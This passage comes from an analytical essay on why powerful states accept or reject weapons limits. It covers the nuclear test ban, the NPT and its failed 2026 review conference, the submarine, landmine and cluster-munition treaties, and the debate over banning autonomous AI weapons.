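No known missile test has destroyed a satellite since Russia's in 2021. The two leading powers have meanwhile turned to weapons that the 2022 pledge does not cover. On 14 September 2026, Secretary of the Air Force Troy Meink acknowledged for the first time that the United States has weapons in orbit. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) mentions the pledge but no withdrawal from it.

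On 1 December the Pentagon confirmed a recent Chinese test of a weapon in orbit. Reuters' sources said the test took place in October and did not create a dangerous debris field (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*). One source described the weapon as part of a system that could attack another satellite with a missile or projectile. President Trump responded that the United States tests weapons in space too.

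This is roughly what Panda and Silverstein predicted in 2022, when they wrote that the United States would find other kinds of anti-satellite weapon more useful. The pledge may survive because it no longer interferes with anyone's plans. But a president could end it with a statement, and Péczeli notes that states can easily reverse or ignore informal commitments when their circumstances change.

### The test ban of 1963

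Washington and Moscow had made a similar arrangement for nuclear tests. When they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union had each set off about two hundred explosions above ground, many of them in 1961 and 1962. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and the two countries later carried out more than a thousand of them between them. China had not yet tested a bomb, and France had only just begun. Both refused to sign and kept testing in the open air, France until 1974 and China until 1980. In a cable declassified decades later, President Kennedy told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, how they might limit or prevent a Chinese bomb, and whether he would act himself or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. Kennedy also had a public reason for the treaty, since fallout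 was putting radioactive strontium into milk and children's teeth. That helps explain why the ban covered the atmosphere, and why about a hundred governments with no plans to test joined it. The exemption for underground tests partly reflected a failure to agree on inspections, but it also let the leading states keep improving their weapons.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which took effect in 1970, lets states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 keep their weapons. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five promise not to help them do so.

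The states without weapons received three things in exchange. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear technology and commits countries that have the technology to share it. It also commits the five nuclear states to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament, though it sets no deadline. On the day the treaty opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would begin talks on limiting their missiles.

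The security guarantee was outside the treaty and much weaker. In June 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain supported a Security Council resolution implying that the Council would act at once if anyone attacked a non-nuclear member with nuclear weapons. But the states most likely to make such an attack could block the Council from acting with a veto, or would be able to once Beijing took China's seat in 1971. American allies already had a better guarantee in the US promise to defend them.

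The treaty requires its non-nuclear members to accept inspections but exempts the five nuclear states. As Baker (2023) describes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, each inspected state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure it, check the layout of the plants and install surveillance to make sure that nobody diverts material to weapons. West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would expose their industrial secrets to competitors, so in December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civil plants as well. The weaker states thus bore almost all of the burden of monitoring, M, and the United States, the leading sponsor, accepted a little of it to get them to sign.

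For two decades, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the sites that states had declared, and Iraq took advantage of this by building secret ones. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed how close Iraq had come to a bomb, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that makes it much easier to investigate undeclared sites. Baker knows of no major failure of the stronger system. But it depends on tips from national intelligence agencies, which gives a few powerful states a great deal of influence over where inspectors look.

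All but ten states have now made a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Five of the ten are the nuclear powers recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built weapons, South Sudan has not joined since it became independent in 2011, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003. France and China did not join until 1992, and China had long denounced the treaty as a way for the superpowers to preserve their monopoly.

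### What Washington and Moscow did together

The declassified record largely supports China's description. In January 1965 a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary, told President Johnson in a secret report that American diplomatic and military influence would shrink as more countries got the bomb. The committee thought new nuclear forces would be dangerous even if friendly countries held them. It was concerned with preserving the American lead as well as preventing war.

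Moscow worried more specifically about West Germany getting close to nuclear weapons. The United States had proposed a NATO fleet that would carry nuclear missiles and have crews from several countries, including West Germany. In the autumn of 1966 Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, worked towards a text that ruled out any transfer of nuclear weapons or of control over them. Washington gave up the fleet, and Moscow accepted wording that allowed American bombs to remain on allied territory, including West Germany's, under American custody. American officials showed Soviet diplomats their interpretation of these clauses in advance, and Moscow did not publicly dispute it.

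In August 1967 the American and Soviet delegates in Geneva presented separate but identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though Soviet missiles were shooting down American aircraft in the Vietnam War.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept cooperating after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that one of its satellites had spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed the finding, several governments put pressure on South Africa, and the test did not take place. South Africa still built six bombs, which it dismantled before joining the treaty in 1991.

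All this fits Coe and Vaynman's theory that the superpowers colluded to keep others from getting the bomb. It also gives some support to their critic Leopoldo Nuti, since in 1966 Germany clearly mattered most to Moscow. Worry about Germany cannot explain the Kalahari message, but Moscow's hostility to South Africa could, because South African troops had recently fought its allies in Angola. The superpowers also made exceptions. In 1969 the Nixon administration stopped pressing Israel to sign the treaty and quietly accepted an Israeli arsenal as long as Israel did not announce it or test a weapon.

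### Is the treaty unfair?

Critics object that the treaty gives some states a permanent privilege based on when they first tested a nuclear weapon. China tested in 1964 and qualified as a state allowed to keep its weapons, while India, which tested ten years later, could join only by giving up the bomb. In a 1998 essay, *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, argued that nuclear weapons could not be legitimate for the security of a few countries and illegitimate for everyone else's. The members also gave up a source of leverage in 1995, when they extended the treaty's original 25-year term indefinitely without setting a date for disarmament.

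Defenders of the treaty reply that a state without nuclear weapons gains mainly from the restraint of its neighbours, which usually have none either. Sweden had spent years on research towards a bomb, but it signed in 1968, and a Nordic arms race would have left it worse off than an unequal treaty did. The original proposal came from Ireland, a small neutral country without nuclear weapons, which campaigned for such an agreement from 1958. The General Assembly endorsed the idea unanimously in 1961. An equal rule would have had to let every state have the bomb, which would have been more dangerous, or let none have it, which the five nuclear powers would have refused.

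This explains well why most states joined, and it means that superpower pressure alone did not produce the treaty. But it does not excuse the five from their promise to disarm, on which their record is mixed. Perkovich reports in *No Losers* that the American and Soviet stockpiles fell from about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads to roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each. But he notes that deployed weapons have not fallen since 2018, that only the United States and Russia have ever negotiated limits on their arsenals, and that China's is growing fast. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian forces, expired in February 2026.

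Many non-nuclear states have lost patience. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. It has been in force since 2021, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

### The 2026 review conference

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it and try to agree on a final document. In spring 2026, diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that they had not reached consensus. He did not put the eight-page draft to the meeting for adoption, so no state formally blocked it.

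The main obstacle to agreement at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats as saying that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which had been under IAEA inspection. In an interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Russia's chief delegate, Andrei Belousov, blamed Israeli and American actions (Chernenko, *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*, 2026).

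The 11th NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to fail. The United States blocked the 2015 document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked the 2022 document over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes. That might make a document easier to agree on, but members disagree about more than Iran. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, the spread of weapons and civil nuclear technology.

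The lack of a document does not change any member's legal duties, and members expressed general support for the treaty throughout the conference. But Viet called a third failure disastrous, and the Arms Control Association's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) warns that the review process is becoming irrelevant. The sponsors seem to value the treaty far more than the meetings, where the other members can hold them to their side of the bargain.

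### What the weaker states were paid

America's allies got the most in return for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Japan and West Germany could have built nuclear weapons but relied on American ones for protection instead. The United States also used threats. In the mid-1970s it told South Korea that a nuclear weapons programme would endanger their whole relationship, and South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975. Few allies have tried to build nuclear weapons since, though it is hard to separate the effect of American protection from that of the threats.

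India also wanted a security guarantee, because China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. In 1967 an Indian envoy sought protection in Moscow, Paris, Washington and London but returned without a firm commitment. India refused to sign the treaty, which offered civil nuclear technology in return for giving up weapons. In 1974 it exploded a device that used plutonium from a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

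The exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, responded by forming a group to tighten controls on their sales, similar to today's controls on AI chips. Treaty members complained that this reduced their access to technology they had been promised. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the group exempted India from its rules. India kept its weapons and gained access to civil nuclear trade, so a state outside the treaty got much of what members had been promised in return for staying unarmed.

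North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but IAEA inspections began only in 1992, and within months they found signs that it was hiding plutonium work. Under a 1994 agreement, it froze its plutonium production in exchange for 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and two modern reactors, due around 2003. The oil often arrived late, and builders poured the first concrete for the reactors only in 2002. That autumn the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil. North Korea withdrew from the treaty a few months later and tested a bomb in 2006. Late deliveries cannot fully explain why the agreement failed, since North Korea had been cheating while the oil was still coming.

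Ukraine had about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads on its territory in 1991, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine gave them up in exchange for reactor fuel, American money and the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

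Iran's case came closest to a plain exchange. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it accepted tight limits on enrichment and extra inspections, and other countries lifted sanctions. President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although Iran was complying. Perkovich judged that this left Iran much closer to being able to make a bomb than it would have been under the deal, and that many countries now wonder whether they can trust the United States in negotiations. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in February 2026. That autumn the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council, where the United States and Russia can each veto a response.

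## Which limits did powerful states refuse or break, and what separates those cases?

A reason for accepting one ban explains little if it applies equally to a ban that states rejected. Britain wanted to end privateering in 1856 and abolish the submarine in 1922 for much the same reason, that both threatened its merchant ships. It succeeded with privateering but failed with submarines. Governments have refused many other limits and have broken several that they had signed.

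### Britain's attempt to abolish the submarine

Russia proposed a ban on submarines at the Hague conference of 1899, but the conference voted it down. CNAS notes that many people then expected submarines to stay near the coast and mainly help countries that could not afford a large navy.

The First World War turned Britain against the submarine. Britain imported much of its food, and German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping in April 1917. At the Paris peace conference of 1919, Britain asked for submarines to be abolished. American war planners defended the submarine as a legitimate weapon but would have accepted a ban that bound everyone, according to a history from the Naval Submarine League, an American association.

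Britain tried again at the Washington conference of 1921–22, which also fixed the battleship ratios. Its delegates argued that weaker countries did not need submarines to defend their coasts, since fast surface ships with anti-submarine equipment could attack despite them. They also warned that if submarines remained, countries with large merchant fleets would have to build more escorts, so taxpayers would save little.

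France refused a limit on submarines. It had just accepted 1.75 tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each, and it wanted to triple its submarine fleet. Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, said that France obviously meant to use such a large fleet to sink merchant ships. The Spectator (1922) reported that Albert Sarraut replied for France that the other powers had fixed its naval tonnage "without taking any account of her manifest needs".

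American naval opinion had also hardened against a submarine ban. Captain Bemis called joining one "a criminal mistake" for a country that might have to fight in the Pacific. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, agreed and wrote that submarines would be most useful against the "two island empires", Britain and Japan.

The comparison with 1856 suggests two reasons for the failure. Britain had granted neutral trading rights in return for the end of privateering, but in 1922 it offered France nothing in return for giving up submarines. The battleship treaty had also made submarines more valuable to France, because they were the main warships it could still build freely. A limit on one weapon can therefore make it harder to agree on a limit for the next.

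### Rules for sinking merchant ships

After failing to abolish submarines, governments tried to regulate them. Under the old law of the sea, before sinking a merchant ship, a warship had to stop it, search it and bring the crew to safety. A submarine had no room for another ship's crew, and once it surfaced even a merchant ship could sink it by ramming.

German submarines mostly obeyed the law in the first months of the First World War. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913. Churchill, then in charge of the navy, told Parliament that these ships would not fight warships, but their captains had instructions to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In 1915 the United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed and Britain refused. After two years of alternating attacks and restraint, Germany returned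 to sinking ships without warning in early 1917, which helped bring the United States into the war.

The powers nevertheless wrote the old rule into a 1922 treaty, which never took effect because France did not ratify it. They repeated the rule in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and in a 1936 protocol that Germany also joined. When war began in September 1939, Hitler ordered his submarines to obey it. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and their crews radioed the positions of submarines to British warships. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that used their radios when stopped.

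Only hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered its forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost, which was roughly the use Roosevelt had foreseen for them. The Nuremberg judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules, but they did not count this in his sentence, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz testified that his own submarines had fought the same way.

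The rule had reached the third level of uptake, a binding treaty, but states gave up almost nothing by signing it in peacetime. In wartime, a submarine that obeyed it lost surprise, its only real advantage.

### Gas and bombs in the same war

In the Second World War, the major powers largely kept the limit on gas warfare but broke the limit on bombing civilians. Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas and hardly used gas in battle. But they bombed enemy cities, although Britain, France and Germany had promised President Franklin Roosevelt in September 1939 not to bomb civilians.

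Germany bombed Warsaw at once, arguing that the city was defended. Poland could do little in return. Hitler was more careful with Britain, which had bombers, and allowed no attacks on civilians without his approval. Then on 24 August 1940 several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin, and the London Blitz followed.

Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference with the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that enemies can coordinate on a limit without talking if it is simple and obvious. A ban on gas is such a limit, because nobody can use a little gas by accident. A rule that allowed bombing a factory but not the houses around it was much harder to keep, because bombers then were rarely accurate enough to hit only the factory.

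But gas was also less useful. If Germany invaded, Britain planned to use explosives against troops on the beaches and keep gas for occupied ports, where dockworkers would lack protection. British air force leaders believed that bombing cities might win the war. The comparison therefore supports clear rules and low military usefulness about equally as explanations for the difference.

### The landmine ban and the armies outside it

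Antipersonnel mines explode when a person steps on them or comes near. The 1980 CCW rules required armies to keep them away from civilians or mark the minefields, but many armies ignored the rules. By the mid-1990s, about 110 million mines were in the ground in 68 countries, according to CNAS. Only 14 governments supported a full ban at the CCW's 1995 review conference, where a single objection would have blocked it.

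Canada pursued a ban separately. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries did so in December 1997. Members promise never to use, make, hold or transfer antipersonnel mines, and must destroy their stocks within four years. The ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines, even those with a device that kills anyone who tampers with them.

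The United States wanted an exception for Korea, where mines would slow a North Korean advance on Seoul, and another for anti-tank systems that scatter antipersonnel mines to keep soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines. The other governments refused both, and President Clinton declined to sign. Russia and China, which have long land borders and had stockpiled millions of mines, said they needed them for defence.

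Britain and France had no hostile neighbours on land, and the Soviet threat their armies had prepared to fight in Germany was gone. They also faced strong public pressure, especially in Britain after Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a minefield in Angola that January. A new Labour government took office there in May. But the United States faced public pressure too. An American, Jody Williams, led the campaign and shared the Nobel Peace Prize for it, and Clinton himself had called for the eventual elimination of these mines. The military need for mines in Korea best explains why he still refused.

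Humanitarian campaigners explain the treaty differently. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, argues that negotiating a humanitarian ban can lower the value governments see in a weapon, and gives landmines and cluster bombs as examples. American behaviour partly supports this. In 2014 the United States, which had never joined the treaty, pledged not to use antipersonnel mines outside Korea. Later administrations changed the policy more than once, and in 2024 the United States sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, ending a 32-year moratorium on exports, according to Mine Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*.

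### Five countries leave

In 2025 five members gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania filed on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last on 20 February 2026. All five governments said Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had changed their security (UN News, 2025).

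A member at war cannot leave this way, because its withdrawal takes effect only when the fighting ends. Ukraine has therefore declared the treaty "suspended". The campaigners' annual survey, Landmine Monitor (2025), calls this unlawful.

The landmine treaty now has 162 members, including recent joiners Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a British mine-clearing charity. MAG also reports that mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. But members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and most still keep to the ban.

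The withdrawals make a good test because the treaty's terms had not changed. Russia was outside it in 1997 and still outside it in 2025, so these countries had always accepted a limit that did not bind their most likely enemy. In the earlier condition, r was zero for the mines they feared most. They could accept this while the danger of invasion seemed remote. Finland joined only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines.

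Of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia, only Norway has kept the mine ban. It hosted the negotiations in 1997 and had made humanitarian disarmament part of its foreign policy. Its border is also short and in the far north, so mines may be worth less to it than to Poland.

Christopher Ford, who had recently been the senior American official for arms control, argues in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* (2021) that limits rarely survive once a strong state sets out to overturn the existing order. Japan left the naval talks in 1936, so the last naval treaty bound only Britain, France and the United States, which hardly feared one another. A third country could also prevent a deal between friendly states, as in 1927, when Britain and the United States failed to agree on cruisers partly because each was judging its needs against Japan.

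### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area. In many common types, 5 to 15 per cent or more of the bombs fail to explode, and these can kill civilians years later. Norway led talks outside the CCW, and 94 states signed a ban in Oslo in 2008. The treaty has about 110 full members today. The United States, Russia and China have not joined, and Washington maintained that the weapon had clear military uses.

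Britain and France did join the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but its definition exempts some of the more modern weapons, which carry fewer than ten heavy bombs that each seek a single target and can disarm themselves. According to CNAS, Australia made sure it could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank weapons. France makes a similar shell with Sweden. These governments mainly gave up older stocks.

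CNAS found in 2022 that no member of the cluster munitions treaty had used the weapons, although non-members Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia had. The United States has supplied cluster munitions to Ukraine since 2023. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first member to leave the treaty, for the same reason it gave for leaving the landmine treaty.

### An inventory of 44 attempts

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions treaty. For each they record the date, legal form, type of rule, motive and outcome. They call an attempt successful if it restrained what states built, deployed or used, even if a few states cheated. Their verdicts fall into these groups:

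- 14 successes without reservation, such as the bans on blinding lasers and on weapons in Antarctica
- 12 successes with some violations or other reservations, such as the Biological Weapons Convention
- 3 partial successes, including the rules on incendiary weapons
- 6 limits that lasted only a while, such as the naval treaties
- 6 failures, including both attempts on submarines
- 3 ancient rules whose effect nobody knows

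They stress military value, but also infer that full bans work better than rules about when an army may use a weapon, and that agreements are easier among fewer states. The inventory supports the point about full bans, though with few cases. Three entries regulate a weapon's use without banning it: the submarine rules, the 1980 rules on mines and the rules on incendiaries. Two failed and one had mixed results. The United States and the Soviet Union did make complicated agreements work, but they only had to satisfy each other, and the limits applied in peacetime.

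Four entries have "retain political control" as the motive, which is close to the idea that rulers ban weapons of the weak. The only clear success was in Japan, where the shoguns kept guns scarce for about 250 years while facing no serious foreign enemy. The popes' bans on the crossbow failed. Henry VIII forbade guns to Englishmen who earned less than £100 a year, then lifted the rule in 1543 because he needed soldiers against France. The fourth, a 1996 arrangement on arms exports, has had some success.

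The inventory has no column for military value, so it cannot show that military value decides the outcome. Scharre and Lamberth judge military value case by case, already knowing how each case ended. Five of the 14 clear successes cover places such as Antarctica, the moon and the seabed, where few governments wanted weapons in the first place.

The choice of cases matters too. The inventory omits the ban on privateering, one of the most lasting, and includes few proposals that failed before anyone signed. It leaves out, for example, the 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control and the 1874 proposal to ban soft lead bullets. Some entries also overlap. Four cover limits on chemical weapons, so there are fewer than 44 independent cases.

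Assessments of whether a limit succeeded can also become outdated. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth classified the limits on nuclear launchers as successful and the landmine ban as generally successful. Since then, the last treaty on launchers has lapsed and five countries have left the landmine ban.

### The cases side by side

The ratings of military utility below are judgements. Where records exist of what officials said before deciding, as they do for germ weapons, the ratings are based on those records. The other ratings are less certain.

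| Limit | Proposer | Utility given up by the strong | Most constrained | Means of checking | Uptake | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privateering, 1856 | Britain, France | Low | United States | Captures at sea | Binding treaty; US own policy | Kept |
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | Russia | Low | No one in particular | Wounds | Binding treaty | Mostly kept |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Switzerland, Netherlands | Moderate for Britain, low for others | Britain | Wounds, captured rounds | Binding treaty without the US | Mostly kept |
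| Submarine ban, 1922 | Britain | Low for Britain, high for France | France | Shipyards | None | – |
| Battleships, 1922 | United States | High, but only a cap | Japan | Shipyards | Binding treaty | Mostly kept until 1936 |
| Gas, 1925 | United States, France | Low to moderate | No one in particular | Battlefield | Binding treaty | Mostly kept where enemies could retaliate |
| Sinking merchant ships, 1930 and 1936 | Britain, United States | High in war | Germany | Sinkings | Binding treaty | Broken |
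| Bombing civilians, 1939 | United States | High, in airmen's view | Britain, Germany | Bomb damage | Joint statement | Broken within a year |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1963 | United States, Britain | Low | China, France | Fallout, sensors | Binding treaty without China and France | Kept by members |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1968 | United States, Soviet Union | None | States without the bomb | Inspectors | Treaty with inspection | Mostly kept |
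| Germ weapons, 1972 | Britain | Low for the US | Soviet Union | None | Binding treaty | Soviet Union cheated |
| Missile defences, 1972 | United States | Moderate | Both sides alike | Satellites | Binding treaty | Mostly kept; US left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | United States | High | Soviet Union | Inspectors | Treaty with inspection | Kept until Russia cheated |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Sweden | Low | United States | None | Binding treaty | Kept |
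| Landmines, 1997 | Canada | Low for Britain and France | States with hostile neighbours | Reports on stocks | Binding treaty without the US, Russia and China | Mostly kept; five left |
| Germ-weapon inspections, 2001 | Members of the 1972 convention | None, but secrets at risk | United States | Site visits | None | – |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Norway | Low for Britain and France | Armies with large stocks | Reports on stocks | Binding treaty without the US, Russia and China | Kept; one left |
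| Satellite tests, 2022 | United States | Low | States yet to test | Radar | Own policy | Kept so far |

### Unequal effect or low military utility?

Unequal effect and low military utility often occur together. The limits on privateering, satellite tests and the spread of nuclear weapons all restricted their strong sponsors little and others more, so we can't use these cases to determine which explanation is right.

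How unequally a limit affects states predicts who will propose it better than who will accept it. In most of the cases, the proposer would have given up less than some other state, but the state that would lose most can usually refuse, as France did over submarines.

Low military utility better explains why states accepted limits that went against their relative advantage. The United States led in blinding lasers and gave them up. Britain, which the bullet ban constrained most, joined once its army no longer planned to use such bullets. The clearest case is the countries that left the landmine treaty. The treaty had always favoured Russia, but they left only when mines became valuable to them. Low utility also predicts compliance fairly well. States broke the rules on submarines and bombing, where obeying put them at a disadvantage in war, and mostly kept the rules on gas and bullets.

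A state may still refuse a limit on a weapon it hardly needs. Russia refused the satellite-test pledge after its own successful test, and the United States refused germ-weapon inspections although it had no germ weapons to give up. Neither explanation accounts for Russia's bargaining for other limits or the American fear of exposing secrets (M in the condition).

States have also accepted limits on weapons they valued highly. The United States and Britain agreed to cap battleships, then the main measure of naval power, under ratios that kept them ahead. This is the best evidence for the unequal-effect explanation. Japan accepted a smaller share but left when it thought it could do better. Neither explanation predicts the Soviet Union's 1987 agreement to destroy more than twice as many intermediate-range missiles as the United States. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to remove American missiles in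 West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and to end an arms race his country could not afford.

Both agreements limited large weapons that other states could count in peacetime, and only a few governments had to agree. Each broke down after a party thought the terms no longer suited it. Russia complained in 2007 that the missile treaty let China build missiles that Russia could not, and within a few years Russia was testing a banned missile. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

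## Will major powers limit autonomous weapons and military decisions made by AI?

Most governments now favour binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia do not. Campaigners have argued for a decade that these weapons are like germ weapons, because they will be cheap enough for anyone to acquire and therefore bad for countries that are already strong. The United States gave up its germ weapons in 1969 because most of its officials saw little use for them. By contrast, it kept its submarines in 1922 because its naval officers expected to need them against Japan. Washington and Beijing have meanwhile moved towards a limit on letting AI make the gravest military decisions.

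### The argument from cheapness

In 2015 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, addressed the CCW delegates in Geneva. He recalled in a 2022 essay that he appealed to their self-interest because he doubted that moral arguments would sway governments that distrusted one another's morals. He argued that a weapon that needs no soldier or pilot can be very small. A drone no bigger than a tin of shoe polish could kill one person at close range, and a shipping container might hold a million of them. One person could launch them all, whereas a million rifles are useless without a million soldiers. Russell concluded that autonomous drones would become a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

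Max Tegmark, a physicist whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, called militarily dominant countries "the biggest losers" in TNW's *'Slaughterbots' are a step away from your neighborhood* (2021) because the weapons would be so cheap. In *Why Banning Killer AI Is Easier Said Than Done*, an extract from a 2017 book, he expected a mass-produced killer drone to cost little more than a smartphone. The United States is hard to threaten partly because few enemies can afford the means, and a weapon at that price would remove some of this protection.

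Russell relies on a parallel with Matthew Meselson, who had made the same argument about anthrax. Russell writes that Nixon became convinced that germ weapons would reduce American security, so the US government has in effect already accepted the argument. But the records of Nixon's decision suggest that officials gave up germ weapons mainly because they had better ones. The precedent supports Russell's argument only if today's armies find small autonomous weapons equally dispensable.

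The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked Russell's 2015 speech, but the Americans and British did not. If cheap autonomous weapons mostly help the weak, both groups misjudged their own interests. Russell suspects that the Americans and British cared most about staying ahead of enemies who would also build AI weapons. The weaker states may have expected to be targets, as people in Pakistan had been for American drones flown by human pilots.

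### Scharre's doubts

In November 2017 Russell and Tegmark's institute showed the CCW delegates *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones kill students and members of Congress. Paul Scharre, who later co-wrote the CNAS study, had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. He answered in IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) that the film worked as propaganda and failed as an argument. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he disputed:

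- Governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

Scharre pointed out that defenders were already working on ways to jam, shoot down and trap small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. But he thought nobody could keep a terrorist from turning a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon, because the technology is so widely available.

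These objections affect different terms of the condition r × D > U + M. Good defences reduce D, the expected harm, and widely available parts reduce r, the share of that harm a ban would remove.

Russell partly accepts the second objection. He told Breaking Defense that no spy agency or inspectorate could find everyone who builds a few drones. The hard step is mass production, which a treaty would stop companies from doing openly. Inspectors could then look for secret factories, as they do for chemical weapons. Without a ban, he expects swarms to become as easy to obtain as assault rifles.

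So Russell and Scharre mainly disagree about whether armies could hold millions of these drones without losing many of them. Governments have guarded nuclear warheads well, but thousands of shoulder-fired missiles went missing from Libyan depots in 2011. Small drones would be more like the missiles, since armies would issue them to ordinary units.

In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) described two recent attacks by non-state groups, one with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one with three remote-controlled boats on a Saudi tanker. He expected larger and more autonomous attacks, but nothing on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. Yemen's Houthi movement has since fired hundreds of drones at ships and at Israel, using Iranian designs and parts. This fits his view that attacks with large numbers of drones require a state's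 resources, but it also shows that a state may be willing to supply non-state groups.

### Ferguson's case for the major powers

In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, the technology investor Charles Ferguson (2026) calls the idea that drone warfare favours small countries a dangerous illusion. He compares today's drone makers to the early internet industry, where a few giant firms replaced many small ones. He expects military AI models in large data centres to direct the weapons, because no human staff could direct hundreds of thousands of them a day. Military strength would then depend on drone factories, AI infrastructure, battlefield data for training, and a government able to use them all. He considers China the most obvious winner, thinks the United States could still do well, and counts Russia and Western Europe as losers.

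If Ferguson is right, the military utility of these weapons, U, is very high for the two countries whose consent matters most. He also expects the burden of monitoring, M, to be prohibitive, because a government could hide or alter the software, and inspectors with enough access to find it would also learn how to attack it. He therefore considers a treaty against lethal AI drones, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, both unwise and unlikely to succeed.

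Ferguson owns shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups, which would give him a reason to dislike limits on AI. But he also complains that export controls on China are too weak, even though stronger ones would reduce Nvidia's sales.

### The evidence from Ukraine and Iran

Events so far seem to favour Tegmark. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, writes that drones cause 80 per cent of the casualties in the Ukraine war, many with models that cost about $500. Russia has lost a third of its Black Sea fleet to a country with almost no navy. In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States spent millions of dollars intercepting drones that cost tens of thousands. Ferguson agrees that both great powers did badly, and says that the United States lost a war it should have won.

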